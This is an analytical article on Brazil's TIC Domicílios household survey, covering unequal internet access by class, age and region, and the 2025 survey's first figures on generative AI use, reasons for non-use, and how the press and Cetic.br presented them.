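# Brazil's TIC Domicílios survey and its measurement of generative AI use

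## The survey and unequal internet access in Brazil, 2005–2025

TIC Domicílios ("ICT Households", where ICT stands for information and communication technologies) is a yearly survey of access to the internet, computers and mobile phones in Brazilian homes, and of how people use them. The research centre Cetic.br has run it since 2005. Interviewers visit homes across the country and ask residents aged 10 or over a fixed set of questions; in 2025 they interviewed 24,535 people. That year the survey asked for the first time about generative AI, software that produces text or images on request. According to Cetic.br's *TIC Domicílios 2025* (2025), the slides for a press conference that December, 32% of internet users said they had used it in the previous three months. Because this is a share of internet users, interpreting it requires knowing who is online in Brazil and what kinds of devices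 and connections they have.

Cetic.br is a department of NIC.br, the non-profit that runs the .br domain and pays for the survey. NIC.br carries out the decisions of CGI.br, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, whose members come from several sectors. The survey is separate from the household survey run by IBGE, the official statistics office, which reports higher figures.

Cetic.br and its TIC Domicílios survey are the same age, and NIC.br's annual report, *Relatório de Atividades 2025*, includes a seminar for Cetic.br's twentieth anniversary. According to *ICT Households*, Cetic.br's introduction for the general public, the survey is meant to help the internet develop in Brazil and inform public policy on digital inclusion. The news site Brasil de Fato reported that the share of urban households with internet access rose from 13% in 2005 to 85% in 2024. Cetic.br surveyed only urban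 areas until it added rural ones in 2008, so comparisons with 2005 have to exclude rural households, 74% of which had access in 2024.

### Users and classes

Cetic.br counts anyone who went online at least once in the three months before the interview as an internet user. A single video call in that period is enough. Cetic.br's *Relatório Metodológico TIC Domicílios 2025*, the survey's methodological report, takes this definition from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications. By this measure, 85% of residents aged 10 or over, or 157 million people, were users in 2025. In Cetic.br's *C2* (2025), the table on people's latest use of the internet, another 2% had last been online three to twelve months earlier, 3% had last been online before that, and one in ten had never used the internet.

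Some people who answer no to the question about internet use do things on a phone that need a connection. Cetic.br counts them under a second, extended concept, which adds people who use the internet on a mobile phone and people who use applications that can't work offline. This raises the total to 88%, or 163 million. The extra six million are disproportionately poor and old. Between the first table, which uses the standard concept, and Cetic.br's *C2A* (2025), which uses the extended one, the share online stays at 99% in the highest social class but rises from 74% to 79% in the lowest, and from 54% to 59% among people aged 60 or over. The largest increase, from 73% to 84%, is among people whose families have no income. The standard definition therefore somewhat exaggerates the gap between rich and poor, at least in whether people are online at all. Cetic.br still uses the standard 157 million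 as its base when it reports what users do, including their use of AI.

Cetic.br assigns households to classes using the Brazilian Economic Classification Criterion, a points system from Abep, the association of Brazilian research companies. A household gets points for the durable goods it owns and for the schooling of its head, and the total places it in one of seven classes (A1, A2, B1, B2, C, D or E). Cetic.br then merges these into A, B, C and DE. Everyone in a household has the same class. Income is not counted, so a household may rank above one that earns more if it owns more durable goods and its head has more schooling. Cetic.br acknowledges that "economic class" would be the more precise term, but uses "social class" in its tables.

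Income alone is not a reliable guide to internet access. In the official table, internet use rises steadily with family income, reaching 97% in the bracket of five to ten minimum wages, then drops to 75% above ten. This drop is implausible. Very few respondents probably report an income that high, so a few unusual cases can move the figure.

Abep revised the points system in 2015, and class figures under the older version aren't comparable with later ones. A computer is a durable good, so part of the class gap in computer ownership may come from the way the classes are defined.

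Cetic.br also excludes some places from the sample, including barracks, prisons, Indigenous settlements and quilombola communities, which descend largely from people who escaped slavery. The Indigenous and quilombola areas make up about 3% of Brazil's census tracts, though many of these tracts are small. People there are probably less connected than other Brazilians, which would make the national figures a little too high.

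### Household access, 2015 to 2025

In 2015, 51% of Brazilian households had internet access. The share reached 71% in 2019 and jumped to 83% in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. It then stayed between 80% and 84% until it reached 86% in 2025. Nationally, most of the growth since 2015 had happened by 2020.

Internet access in the poorest households, classes DE, rose from 16% in 2015 to 50% in 2019, 67% in 2023 and 73% in 2025, continuing through the years when the total hardly moved. In class C, it rose from 56% to 92% over the decade. Access was already high in classes A and B. Boehm (2023), reporting for the news agency Agência Brasil, gave 99% for class A in 2015 and 98% in 2023, while class B rose from 88% to 98%. Fabio Storino, who coordinates the survey, told J1 Diário that the gap between A and DE had shrunk from 83 percentage points in 2015 to 39 in 2021. By 2025 it was about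 27 points, and more than a quarter of the poorest households still had no connection.

Household and personal internet access rates differ slightly. In 2025, 73% of households in classes D and E had internet access, while 74% of people in those classes were users, or 79% under the extended concept. A person can go online at work, on a neighbour's Wi-Fi or with mobile data, and may still say that the home has no internet. Pitta (2025), in *Rethinking Household Internet Access*, a presentation to an International Telecommunication Union meeting, called the Brazilian results consistent overall but noted some discrepancies between the two measures.

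Internet use now varies far more by age than by region. In 2025, at least 92% of people in every age group under 45 were users, compared with 86% of those aged 45 to 59 and 54% of those aged 60 and over. In the oldest group, 38% had never been online. Regionally, use ranged from 82% in the North and Northeast to 90% in the South, and the gap is smaller under the extended concept, at 87% against 92%. Rural areas have caught up considerably, with use rising from 34% of residents in 2015 to 77% in 2025, compared with 86% in urban areas.

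Of the 28 million people who remain offline, 23 million live in urban areas, although rural people are more likely to be offline. The Southeast, the richest and most populous region, has more people offline (12 million) than the Northeast (9 million). About 16 million of those offline are 60 or older, and 20 million have at most *ensino fundamental*, the first nine years of school. Half of all those offline belong to classes DE.

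### Phones, computers and data plans

The first reason to doubt that the divide is closing is what people use to get online, even though access figures alone could suggest that it is and that it will close further as the population ages.

| 2025 | Share of | A | B | C | DE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the internet | residents aged 10 or over | 99% | 95% | 87% | 74% |
| Go online by phone only | internet users | 5% | 35% | 67% | 87% |
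| Have a computer at home | households | 97% | 78% | 34% | 10% |
| Have cable or fibre | households with internet | 95% | 88% | 75% | 60% |
| Ran out of mobile data in the previous three months | mobile phone owners | 12% | 28% | 40% | 49% |

The bases differ from row to row, but the first two rows can be combined. Of every hundred residents in classes DE, 26 are not internet users and about 64 go online by phone and never by computer, which leaves around ten who go online with something besides a phone. In class A, the same calculation leaves 94. The gap between the classes is therefore 25 points for internet use and more than 80 points for going online with anything besides a phone.

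In 2025, 65% of Brazil's internet users, or roughly 100 million people, went online only by phone. Phone-only use is more common among Black users (73%) than white users (54%), and among people aged 60 or over (81%) than those aged 16 to 24 (56%). The gap by education is even wider: 24% of users with higher education rely only on the phone, compared with 84% of those who got no further than *ensino fundamental*. Phone-only use shows no sign of declining as more homes get connected. In 2022, 62% of all users and 84% of those in classes DE were phone-only, according to Itabira Online's report on that year's survey. Both figures were three points higher in 2025, though a change of that size may be partly due to chance.

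Few internet users without a computer at home go online with one elsewhere, such as at work, at school or in a library. In homes with a computer, 69% of internet users went online by computer, compared with 8% in homes without one. Most homes have no computer. Cetic.br's *A*, the official table on household equipment, lists mobile phones in 94% of households, laptops in 23% and desktop computers in 12%.

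Home connections have improved more than devices. In 2016, 28% of connected households had cable or fibre as their main connection, and by 2025 the share was 73%. In classes DE, the share rose from 49% to 60% between 2024 and 2025. Fixed broadband is still less common in poorer households. Cetic.br's *A5*, the table on types of connection, shows that 67% of connected households with an income of up to one minimum wage have it, compared with 93% of those with five to ten. Boehm reported that 25% of connected DE households shared their connection with a neighbour in 2023, compared with 1% in class A.

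Mobile data fills gaps in internet access, but only until the allowance runs out. Cetic.br first asked about this in 2025, when 39% of mobile phone owners, or 64 million people, said they had run out of data at least once in the previous three months. The share was 54% in the North, 49% in the Northeast and 32% in the Southeast. It was also higher than average among prepaid customers.

The effects of running out of mobile data also depend on class. Among phone owners in classes DE, the poorest, 22% had been unable to use any of their usual apps after their data ran out, and another 18% could use only some of them. In class A, the figures were 6% and 4%. Phone owners in classes DE were also more likely to have bought extra credit or an additional package (37%, against 10% in class A).

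O Popular's *Pesquisa da Anatel revela desigualdade digital no Brasil* reports on a separate survey by the telecoms regulator Anatel and the consumer institute Idec. In that survey, 63.8% of people had given up using banking or financial services because they had neither mobile data nor Wi-Fi, and 55.2% had stopped studying for the same reason. Among lower-income consumers, 11.6% had spent more than 15 days without access, compared with 2.2% of those earning more than three minimum wages.

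### Meaningful connectivity

Cetic.br measures the quality of a person's internet access with a "meaningful connectivity" score from 0 to 9, with one point for each of nine conditions. The conditions fall into four groups: affordability, devices, connection quality, and the setting in which a person uses the internet.

A hypothetical cleaner goes online every day, always by phone, on a prepaid plan. She lives with three other people, and the four of them share two phones. Their home has a fast fibre line, which is expensive for the family. Her score works out as follows.

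| Group | Condition | Her situation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordability | Cost of the home connection | Takes a large part of a small income | 0 |
| Affordability | Mobile plan | Prepaid | 0 |
| Devices | Devices per person | Two phones for four people | 0 |
| Devices | Computer at home | None | 0 |
| Devices | Use of different devices | Phone only | 0 |
| Connection quality | Type of home connection | Fibre | 1 |
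| Connection quality | Speed of home connection | Fast | 1 |
| Setting of use | Frequency of use | Every day | 1 |
| Setting of use | Use in different places | At home and at work | 1 |

She scores 4 out of 9. If the family gave up the fibre line and relied on mobile data, she would lose two points and fall into the lowest of Cetic.br's four bands, 0 to 2. If the line instead became affordable for them and everyone in the family got a phone, she would score 6. However good the fibre was, she couldn't reach the top band, 7 to 9, while she had a prepaid plan, no computer at home and only a phone to use.

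This result follows from the design of the score, which is debatable. Three of the nine points concern devices, and someone who uses only a phone and has no computer at home loses two of them. A person who does everything they want on a good phone might reasonably object to the low score. All nine conditions also have equal weight, so going online daily counts as much as having a computer at home. But the score does register differences that the user count misses, since the cleaner and an engineer with a laptop and a contract phone each count as one user there.

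In 2025, 30% of the population scored 0 to 2 points, 29% scored 3 or 4, 21% scored 5 or 6, and 20% scored 7 to 9. More than half the country was in the lower two bands, although 85% of people were internet users. When Cetic.br first published a study of the score, Brasil de Fato reported that 22% of Brazilians had satisfactory connectivity, with only 10% in the Northeast and 11% in the North.

The bottom band shrank from 40% in 2021 to 34% in 2024 and 30% in 2025. The top band grew from 16% to 22% by 2023, stayed there in 2024 and then fell to 20%. That drop of two percentage points may not reflect a real change, particularly as Cetic.br redrew its sample for 2025 using the new census. All the growth in 2025 was in the band scoring 3 or 4 points, which rose from 24% to 29%. The spread of fibre among poorer households may explain this, since fibre can add two points to a person's score even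 if they have no computer at home. This is only a guess, because Cetic.br interviews different people each year and can't track anyone's movement between bands.

### Digital skills

None of the nine conditions measures digital skills, although Brasil de Fato's description of meaningful connectivity includes them. Cetic.br asks about these skills in a separate part of the questionnaire.

Use of Gov.br, the federal government's portal for public services, is at best indirect evidence of skill, since some people have no need to deal with the government. In 2025, 94% of class A internet users aged 16 or over had used it to obtain a public service, compared with 35% in classes DE. By education, the share ranged from 82% of users with higher education to 26% of those with *ensino fundamental*. These figures include people who had someone else do it for them, as 12% of all internet users aged 16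 or over did.

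## The first questions on generative AI, 2025

In 2025, Cetic.br asked its first questions about generative AI, using a new sampling method. It had redesigned its sample around the up-to-date list of homes from the 2022 census, partly so that it could publish results for individual states. The accuracy of the 32% figure depends largely on who was in this sample and how they understood the question.

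### Sample and fieldwork

Cetic.br draws the sample in stages. It starts with 449,639 census tracts, the small areas into which the census divides the country, and combines many of them so that most of the resulting units have at least 60 occupied homes. It sorts the units into 378 groups by location, by whether they are urban, rural or a favela, and by how many of their residents live in homes with at most one bathroom. The bathroom measure substitutes for income because no income figures by tract were available at the time. Cetic.br then randomly selects 2,070 units from these groups, with larger units more likely to be chosen. Interviewers list every home in the selected tracts, and a second random draw determines which homes they visit.

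Only one person per home answers the individual questions. If nobody in the home is aged 9 to 17, that person is a randomly chosen adult. Otherwise, there is a 54% chance that the household goes to TIC Kids Online Brasil (a survey of children that shares the fieldwork), a 35% chance that interviewers question someone aged 10 to 17 for TIC Domicílios, and an 11% chance that they question an adult. Adults who live with someone in that age group are therefore scarce in the sample, and each of them counts for more when Cetic.br weights the answers. Results for these adults are probably less precise than the number of interviews suggests.

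According to Cetic.br's fieldwork report, *Relatório de Coleta de Dados TIC Domicílios 2025* (2025), 319 interviewers collected the data between March and September 2025, though the slides from December give August as the last month. They read the questions aloud from a tablet, face to face, and went back to a home up to four times if they couldn't get an interview. They reached 27,177 of the 41,145 planned households, or 66%, in 720 municipalities. They interviewed someone for TIC Domicílios in 24,535 of these households and used the other 2,642 for the children's survey. Cetic.br later checked a third of the completed interviews through return visits, recordings and phone calls.

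In 8% of cases nobody was at home or free to answer. The household or the chosen person refused in another 7%, and a doorman or someone else kept interviewers out in 4%. About 7% of the addresses were not homes in use, because they were empty, for sale, used as shops or holiday houses, or did not exist. Without those addresses, the response rate would be a little over 70%.

Response rates ranged from 46% in Rio de Janeiro to 85% in Sergipe, a small state in the Northeast. São Paulo and Minas Gerais were both at 56%, so the three most populous states were all below 60%. Cetic.br had expected some of this and added extra tracts in five states, including Rio.

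Interviewers had the most trouble in violent areas and in places with many apartment blocks or gated condominiums. Cetic.br's weights correct for sex, age, schooling, employment, and urban or rural location, but not for social class. If residents of apartment blocks and gated condominiums are richer than other people of the same age and schooling, missing them may lead the survey to slightly understate AI use. Missing residents of violent areas, who are probably poorer, would have the opposite effect, so the two errors may partly cancel out.

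### The three questions

Cetic.br placed the AI questions in the part of the questionnaire about internet use.

| Subject of the question | Who answered | Answers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a generative AI tool | Internet users | Used or did not use |
| Purpose | AI users | Personal use; research or assignments for school or college; professional or work use |
| Reason for not using AI | Internet users who had not used it | No interest or need; concerns about security or privacy; lack of skill; not knowing that such tools exist; another reason |

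Respondents could give several purposes and several reasons, so the percentages for these two questions add up to more than 100.

Cetic.br aligned the questions with those that Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, introduced in the same year, so results for Brazil and EU countries can be compared directly. Cetic.br also takes part in an International Telecommunication Union expert group that has been discussing how to measure AI use in household surveys.

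Questions meant for comparison across many countries have to be general, and these require people to recognise that what they used was generative AI. A person who asks ChatGPT for a recipe probably will, but someone who reads an automatic summary above a page of search results may not, and would then answer no. Before the fieldwork, Cetic.br ran ten trial interviews, all in the state of São Paulo, to check how the questions flowed and how long they took (the whole interview averaged 34 minutes). Ten interviews are very few for finding out how people across Brazil understand a term that some of them had never heard.

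### AI use by group

The table gives AI use among internet users first, because Cetic.br reports it that way. The last column is the product of the other two and estimates AI use among all residents aged 10 or over. "Brown" translates *parda*, the official Brazilian category for people of mixed descent.

| Group | AI users, as share of internet users | Internet users, as share of residents | AI users, as share of residents |
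|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 32% | 85% | 27% |
| Class A | 69% | 99% | 68% |
| Class B | 52% | 95% | 49% |
| Class C | 32% | 87% | 28% |
| Classes DE | 16% | 74% | 12% |
| Higher education | 59% | 98% | 58% |
| Secondary | 29% | 91% | 26% |
| Elementary | 17% | 74% | 13% |
| Aged 10 to 15 | 40% | 94% | 38% |
| Aged 16 to 24 | 55% | 95% | 52% |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 44% | 95% | 42% |
| Aged 35 to 44 | 30% | 92% | 28% |
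| Aged 45 to 59 | 18% | 86% | 15% |
| Aged 60 or over | 6% | 54% | 3% |
| Men | 35% | 82% | 29% |
| Women | 30% | 88% | 26% |
| Urban | 34% | 86% | 29% |
| Rural | 18% | 77% | 14% |
| White | 37% | 87% | 32% |
| Black | 30% | 82% | 25% |
| Brown | 30% | 86% | 26% |

Among internet users, people in class A were more than four times as likely to have used AI as those in classes D and E. Schooling counts towards a household's class, so class and education are not independent explanations of this gap.

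Cetic.br groups people in the education figures by the level they are attending or have attended, whether or not they finished it. University students count under higher education, and most children aged 10 to 15 count under elementary. AI use in that age group is 40%, far above the 17% for everyone at the elementary level. AI use among adults who left school at that level must therefore be well below 17%, so the gap between them and graduates is wider than the one in the table.

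AI use also varied with employment, though less than with class or age. It was 39% among internet users in the labour force and 22% among those outside it, a group that includes both students and pensioners. Among workers, it was 43% for those in formal jobs and 33% for those in informal ones.

Class C has a low rate of AI use, but it is so large that around half of Brazil's 50 million AI users seem to belong to it. Its 12 million offline residents make up 13% of the class, which implies a total of about 92 million people, of whom 80 million are online and roughly 25 million have used AI. The same calculation gives about 6 million AI users in classes DE, which leaves fewer than 20 million in A and B together. These estimates are rough because they are based on rounded percentages.

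#### Margins of error

Cetic.br estimates its margins of error by resampling its own data 200 times and measuring how much each result varies. It publishes a margin for every table cell at 95% confidence. A simpler calculation can show which gaps in AI use might be due to chance. If 85% of the people interviewed were internet users, nearly 21,000 answered the first AI question. In a simple random sample of that size, the margin on 32% would be about 0.6 percentage points. The real margin is larger because neighbours tend to resemble each other and some respondents' answers are given more weight. Even if it were three times as large, it would be below 2 points, or about 3 million people.

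Class A is small, so its figure has the largest margin of error. If the sample had only 300 internet users from class A, the margin on its 69% would be about 5 points, or 10 if clustering and weighting doubled it. Class B, at 52%, would still be clearly lower. The gaps between B and C (20 points) and between C and DE (16 points) are based on many more interviews. The 5-point gap between men and women is probably also larger than its margin of error. With about 10,000 users of each sex and the same doubling, that margin is under 3 points.

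### From internet users to all residents

The ratio of generative AI use in class A to that in classes DE is 4.3 among internet users and 5.8 among all residents. The ratio is higher among all residents because nearly everyone in class A is online, while more than a quarter of people in classes DE don't use the internet.

The result depends slightly on the definition of internet user. Cetic.br's final summary of 2026 puts internet use in classes DE at 79%, which matches its table for the extended concept. The slides from December 2025 have 74%, which follows the standard concept. Both figures are correct, but 74% is the right one for this multiplication because the AI figures are also based on the standard concept.

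The survey did not measure how many of the extra people in the extended count have used AI. Its questionnaire, Cetic.br's *tic domicilios 2025 questionario v1.0* (2025), has a short module for people who say they have not used the internet, which covers e-mail, messaging on WhatsApp or Telegram, social media, and searches on Google or Bing. Those who have done any of these things then answer questions about when, how often, where and on what device, but not about AI. If the extra people in DE used AI at the same rate as other internet users in those classes, which is unlikely, the share of DE residents using AI would be just under 13% instead of just under 12%, and the share in class A would be 5.4 times as high. So the definition of an internet user affects the result much less than whether the share is calculated among internet users or all residents.

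Age gaps widen more than class gaps when all residents are counted, not just internet users. Among internet users, people aged 16 to 24 were about nine times as likely to have used AI as those aged 60 or over. Among all residents, they were about sixteen times as likely. The second ratio is approximate because it relies on a figure rounded to 6%, which could mean 5.5% to 6.5%. The gap between men and women narrows from 5 percentage points to about 2, because more women than men are online.

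Lack of internet access doesn't explain most of the difference between rich and poor. Of every hundred residents in classes DE, 26 are offline, 12 have used AI, and 62 are online but haven't used it. If all 26 came online and took up AI at the same rate as those already online, the share of AI users would rise only from 12% to 16%. Most internet users in these classes go online only by phone, which may be part of the reason for low use, though the figures by class don't isolate the effect of the device.

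### Purposes

Cetic.br found that 84% of people who used generative AI had done so for personal purposes, 53% for school or college research or assignments, and 50% for work. Among users attending school or university, 86% had used it for their studies.

| AI users | Personal | Study | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 84% | 53% | 50% |
| Men | 88% | 48% | 52% |
| Women | 80% | 58% | 49% |
| Higher education | 86% | 54% | 69% |
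| Secondary | 89% | 47% | 41% |
| Elementary | 67% | 67% | 23% |
| In the labour force | 86% | 49% | 61% |
| Outside the labour force | 79% | 66% | 19% |
| Formal workers | 87% | 47% | 65% |
| Informal workers | 84% | 49% | 59% |

The high figure for study at the elementary level (67%) is probably due to schoolchildren again. More surprisingly, 19% of AI users outside the labour force said they had used AI for work. Some may have left a job earlier in the three-month period, and others may have counted an unpaid task or writing a CV as work.

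Among workers who use AI, similar shares of formal (65%) and informal (59%) workers have used it for work. The 6-point gap may be due to chance. The sample included about 6,700 AI users. If about 4,500 of them were workers, split evenly between the two groups, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly 3 points, or close to 6 if doubled to allow for clustering and weighting.

But this comparison leaves out people who have never used AI, who make up a larger share of informal workers than of formal ones. Multiplying the two rates shows that about 28% of all online workers in formal jobs have used AI for work, compared with 19% of those in informal jobs. The gap is much wider by education. About 41% of internet users with higher education have used AI for work, compared with 12% of those with secondary schooling and 4% of those with elementary schooling. The last figure is low partly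 because the group includes children, most of whom don't have jobs.

### Questions left out

TIC Domicílios counts anyone who used AI at least once in three months as a user. Its 2025 questions did not cover frequency, so someone who tried a chatbot once counts the same as someone who uses one all day. Cetic.br did ask about frequency in a separate survey on privacy. Among AI users aged 16 or over, 29% used AI every day or almost every day, another 33% at least once a week, and 14% less than once a month (table *PR18*). Daily use was more common among those with higher education (38%) than among those with at most elementary schooling (20%), so the education gap in how much people use AI is probably wider than the gap in whether they have used it.

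Far fewer middle-aged people than young people have tried AI, however, and those who have seem to use it more regularly, perhaps because they use it for work. In the same table, 33% of AI users aged 45 to 59 used it daily or almost daily, compared with 24% of those aged 16 to 24. The 55% for young people in TIC Domicílios may therefore include many occasional users.

TIC Domicílios also has no figures on which tools people used. Cetic.br's *D7* (2026), a table from an online panel of internet users aged 16 or over, shows that 47% had used ChatGPT, 42% Meta AI on WhatsApp and 30% Google's Gemini. The panel reached people in a different way, so its percentages can't be used to break down the 32%. Meta AI's popularity still matters for interpreting the household survey, because the assistant is inside an app that most Brazilian internet users already have, and some people may use it without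 thinking of it as a generative AI tool.

Cetic.br also did not ask whether people paid for access. Free and paid versions can differ in the models they offer and in how much a person may use them. These differences could add to the class gap in ways the survey can't measure.

Quality of use is harder to measure in a household interview. The three purposes are broad, so copying out a finished essay and asking for an explanation of a difficult chapter both count as study. The rest of the questionnaire provides some indirect evidence, because Cetic.br also asked internet users about twelve digital skills, including using a formula in a spreadsheet, writing a program, and checking whether online information was true. Since the same people answered both sets of questions, researchers can use the survey's microdata (the anonymised individual answers) to compare how often AI users and other internet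 users of the same age and schooling check what they read.

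## How the findings were presented and read, December 2025 to 2026

Cetic.br published the first AI results on 9 December 2025 and put them ahead of its new figures on online betting and mobile data. Its press release, *50 million Brazilians already use AI* (2025), opens with the number of users, and the headline adds that potential benefits "remain limited to higher income and education levels". The English version is a machine translation, so the wording may not be Cetic.br's own.

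Alexandre Barbosa, the manager of Cetic.br, argued in the release that inequality in AI use between income and education groups is becoming noticeable as AI matters in more areas of daily life. Fabio Storino, the survey's coordinator, said that access to technology is not enough if people have poor connections or lack digital skills. Storino added that the benefits of AI, such as higher productivity and new ways of learning, may therefore continue to go mainly to groups that already had more opportunities.

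The headline is stronger than Storino's argument, which was about what may happen. It also fits poorly with the number of users in each class, since classes C, D and E account for roughly 31 million of the 50 million users. The release refers to income, but its figures are for social class, which is based on durable goods and schooling.

### The wording of the release

According to the release, generative AI is "part of the routine" of "more than a third (32%)" of internet users, but 32% is slightly less than a third. "Routine" is also too strong, because the survey counted anyone who had used AI even once in the previous three months. In a separate online survey, Cetic.br's *Usuários de ferramenta de inteligência artificial, por frequência de uso* (2026), 62% of AI users aged 16 or over used it at least once a week. If the same were true of the 50 million AI users, about a fifth of Brazil's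 internet users would use AI at least weekly.

The release also says that 86% of students at schools or universities use AI for research or assignments. This must be a share of the students who use AI, not of all students, because far fewer than 86% of young people had used AI at all.

The translation may have introduced some of these errors. The Portuguese slides that Cetic.br showed at the press conference contain neither "routine" nor "more than a third". Their chart has a neutral title, "use of generative artificial intelligence tools", and gives the figure as 32%. Translation is less likely to explain why the share of prepaid customers who ran out of mobile data is 52% in the release and 68% in the slides.

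The release also describes the adoption of AI as rapid. That is accurate, although a single survey can't measure speed. Hardly anyone outside the technology industry had used a tool like ChatGPT before it became available in November 2022, and use grew from close to zero to 32% in under three years.

### Press, industry and policy

The Brasilians' *Internet Access Grows Across Social Classes, But Remains Unequal* is an English version of a report by the news agency Agência Brasil. The article deals mostly with unequal internet access and discusses AI only after online betting. It reports differences in AI use by class, education and age, but not the reasons people gave for not using it.

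The article also applies some percentages to the wrong population. It puts AI use at 32% of Brazilians, which would be about 59 million people aged 10 or over, but the correct share of residents is 27%.

Another error of this kind understates the inequality. In the article, 69% of professionals with higher education use AI for work, compared with 23% of workers with elementary education, a ratio of three to one. But those percentages are shares of AI users, and among all internet users the ratio is about ten to one.

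Almost a year later, the newspaper Gazeta Mercantil connected inequality and AI more directly. Neri (2026) wrote in the headline of *Brasil tem 168,7 milhões de usuários de internet* that digital inequality limits access to AI and services, and mentioned problems with equipment, costs and training in the subheading. The figure of 168.7 million users comes from IBGE, not Cetic.br.

The TIC Domicílios results support only part of that claim. Some people can't use AI because they are offline, but even in classes DE most of those who have not used it are online. Equipment and costs may hold many of them back, but the survey did not ask non-users about either.

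Febraban, the federation of Brazilian banks, cited the 50 million figure as evidence of an accelerated expansion of AI, alongside a McKinsey finding that 88% of organisations worldwide use AI in at least one area and an OECD count of about 200 AI applications in government. Febraban correctly gave the 32% as a share of internet users aged 10 or over, but wrote that they "já utilizaram" ("have already used") generative AI, omitting the survey's three-month limit. Neither the press release nor the slides mention that limit in connection with AI, so Febraban may have followed them. The difference is probably small for such a new technology, though the survey's figure excludes anyone who tried a chatbot in 2024 and then stopped using it.

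In the release, Renata Mielli, the coordinator of CGI.br, responded to the finding that 30 million people had bet online by calling for stronger regulation and more public education about the risks. Nobody quoted in the release proposed a measure on AI.

### Reasons for not using AI

The third AI question was for the 68% of internet users who had not used AI, about 107 million people. They could give more than one reason for not using it.

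| Reason | Share of non-users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of interest or need | 76% | 81 million |
| Concerns about security or privacy | 63% | 67 million |
| Lack of skill | 58% | 62 million |
| Not knowing that such tools exist | 52% | 56 million |
| Another reason | 1% | 1 million |

These answers can be read in two ways. One is that most non-users are excluded because they don't know how to use AI or have never heard of it, and training or information might change that. On this reading, more people were unaware of generative AI (56 million) than had used it (50 million). The other is that most non-users have chosen not to use AI because they see no use for it or don't trust it, so their non-use is little cause for concern.

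Cetic.br emphasised exclusion. The press release gives only one reason for not using generative AI, lack of skill, which 65% of non-users with elementary education cited. It omits the 76% who cited lack of interest or need. It also omits the 58% of all non-users who cited lack of skill, which would have shown that the elementary group was only seven points above the total. The slides chart all the reasons, but the note beside the chart highlights only two figures, both for people with elementary education: 65% for lack of skill and 63% for not knowing that the tools exist.

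#### Differences by education

Lack of awareness seems to vary more with education than lack of skill does. People with elementary schooling, perhaps 45 million of the 107 million non-users, raise the overall percentages for both. Among other non-users, the average is about 45% for lack of awareness and a little over 50% for lack of skill. The percentages for people with elementary schooling are nearly 20 points higher for awareness and about 12 points higher for skill. These estimates are rough because they rely on rounded counts of the people offline at each level of education.

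Some of the elementary group's lack of skill may have more to do with age than with schooling, since the group includes many children and older people.

Choice is probably a better description of non-users with higher education, most of whom are likely to have computers and good connections, and to know people who use AI. But they make up only about one in eight non-users. Among internet users with higher education, 41% had not used AI, which is something like 12 to 14 million people.

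#### Overlapping answers

Many non-users gave reasons that fit both readings. Lack of interest or need (76%) and not knowing that such tools exist (52%) add up to 128%, so at least 28% of non-users, or 30 million people, gave both reasons. If they had never heard of generative AI, their lack of interest can't have been an informed refusal.

The same method sets limits on how many people fit each reading. In the table below, an "obstacle" means lack of skill or not knowing that the tools exist. At least 58% of non-users cited an obstacle, because 58% cited lack of skill.

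| Reasons given | Lowest possible share of non-users | Highest possible share of non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of interest or need, but no obstacle | 0% | 42% |
| Lack of interest or need, and an obstacle | 34% | 76% |
| An obstacle, but not lack of interest or need | 0% | 24% |

At least a third of non-users, and possibly three quarters, therefore cited both a lack of interest or need and an obstacle. At most a quarter cited only an obstacle. Training alone is therefore unlikely to turn most non-users into users, since most would also have to find something they want to do with AI. The figures also count against the view that non-users have simply decided not to use it. The microdata would give the exact size of each group.

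The percentages add up to 250, so the average non-user gave two and a half reasons. At least 15% of non-users cited both security or privacy concerns and not knowing that such tools exist, which seems inconsistent. Some may have meant that they knew too little about AI, or may have formed a view during the interview. Others may have agreed with whatever the interviewer suggested.

The survey's question about why households lack internet access shows how this could happen. Interviewers read out a list of reasons and record a yes or no for each. If they did the same for AI, people could easily agree with reasons they would never have thought of themselves.

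That question also separates lack of need from lack of interest, and households that give several reasons then pick the main one. Both features would have helped here. The AI question combines need and interest, so a retired farmer with no use for a chatbot gives the same answer as a graphic designer who dislikes the technology. Cetic.br's *Relatório de Coleta de Dados* mentions no follow-up question about the main reason for not using AI, so a person who mostly doesn't care about AI but also doubts their own skill counts equally towards the percentages for lack of need or interest and for lack of skill.

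None of the four listed reasons concerns price, devices or connections, although Storino's argument was partly about connections. Only 1% of non-users gave another reason, but people rarely add their own after hearing a list, so this is weak evidence that cost doesn't matter. In Cetic.br's online survey, 16% of AI users who had only a phone used AI daily or almost daily, compared with 33% of those who had both a phone and a computer. This gives Storino's argument some indirect support, but the difference may partly reflect the kinds of jobs that people with computers have.

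### From unequal use to unequal benefit

TIC Domicílios shows that AI use is unequal. The claim that the benefits of AI are also unequal is an inference, because the survey had no questions about whether AI had saved people time, raised their income or helped them learn.

For work, the inference is reasonable. People who don't use AI in their jobs can't become more productive by using it, and the education gap in use at work is very large. But the gap in benefits could be larger or smaller than the gap in use. For example, a street vendor who gets help with a first business plan may gain more than a lawyer who shortens a few e-mails.

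It is weaker for education. Many students use AI for their assignments, and some probably learn less as a result. If students from richer families use AI more, they could be getting more of both the harm and the benefit.

The release also warns that unequal access and use "can create a cycle of exclusion". In such a cycle, people with little schooling would not use AI, would therefore miss out on better jobs or education, and would then be even less likely to use the next technology. The 2025 results fit this account, but they would look the same if schooling led to both AI use and better jobs while AI itself made no difference. Telling these explanations apart would require following the same people for several years, which Cetic.br does not do.

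Repeating the AI questions would at least show whether the gap between classes is closing. Household internet access is an encouraging precedent, since the gap between rich and poor has narrowed greatly since 2015, but most homes outside classes A and B still have no computer.

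## Other surveys and the figures of 2026

By 5 December 2026, Cetic.br had released no results from TIC Domicílios 2026, so the 32% from 2025 was still its latest household figure for generative AI. Other surveys' figures for Brazil range from 43% to 93%. Differences in questions, methods and dates account for part of this spread, but some of it has no clear explanation.

Fundação Itaú, which is linked to the bank Itaú, has run two surveys on AI with the polling institute Datafolha. Datafolha's *Consumo e uso da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2025) covers the first, and C-Level Folha's *Uso de IA cresce no Brasil* (2026) covers the second, released on 2 December 2026. The consultancy Bain ran its own survey in July 2025. Cetic.br also ran two online surveys that year, one about privacy and one about how people find and check information. NIC.br's *Painel TIC Integridade da Informação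 2025* (2026) summarises the latter.

| Survey | Dates and method | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
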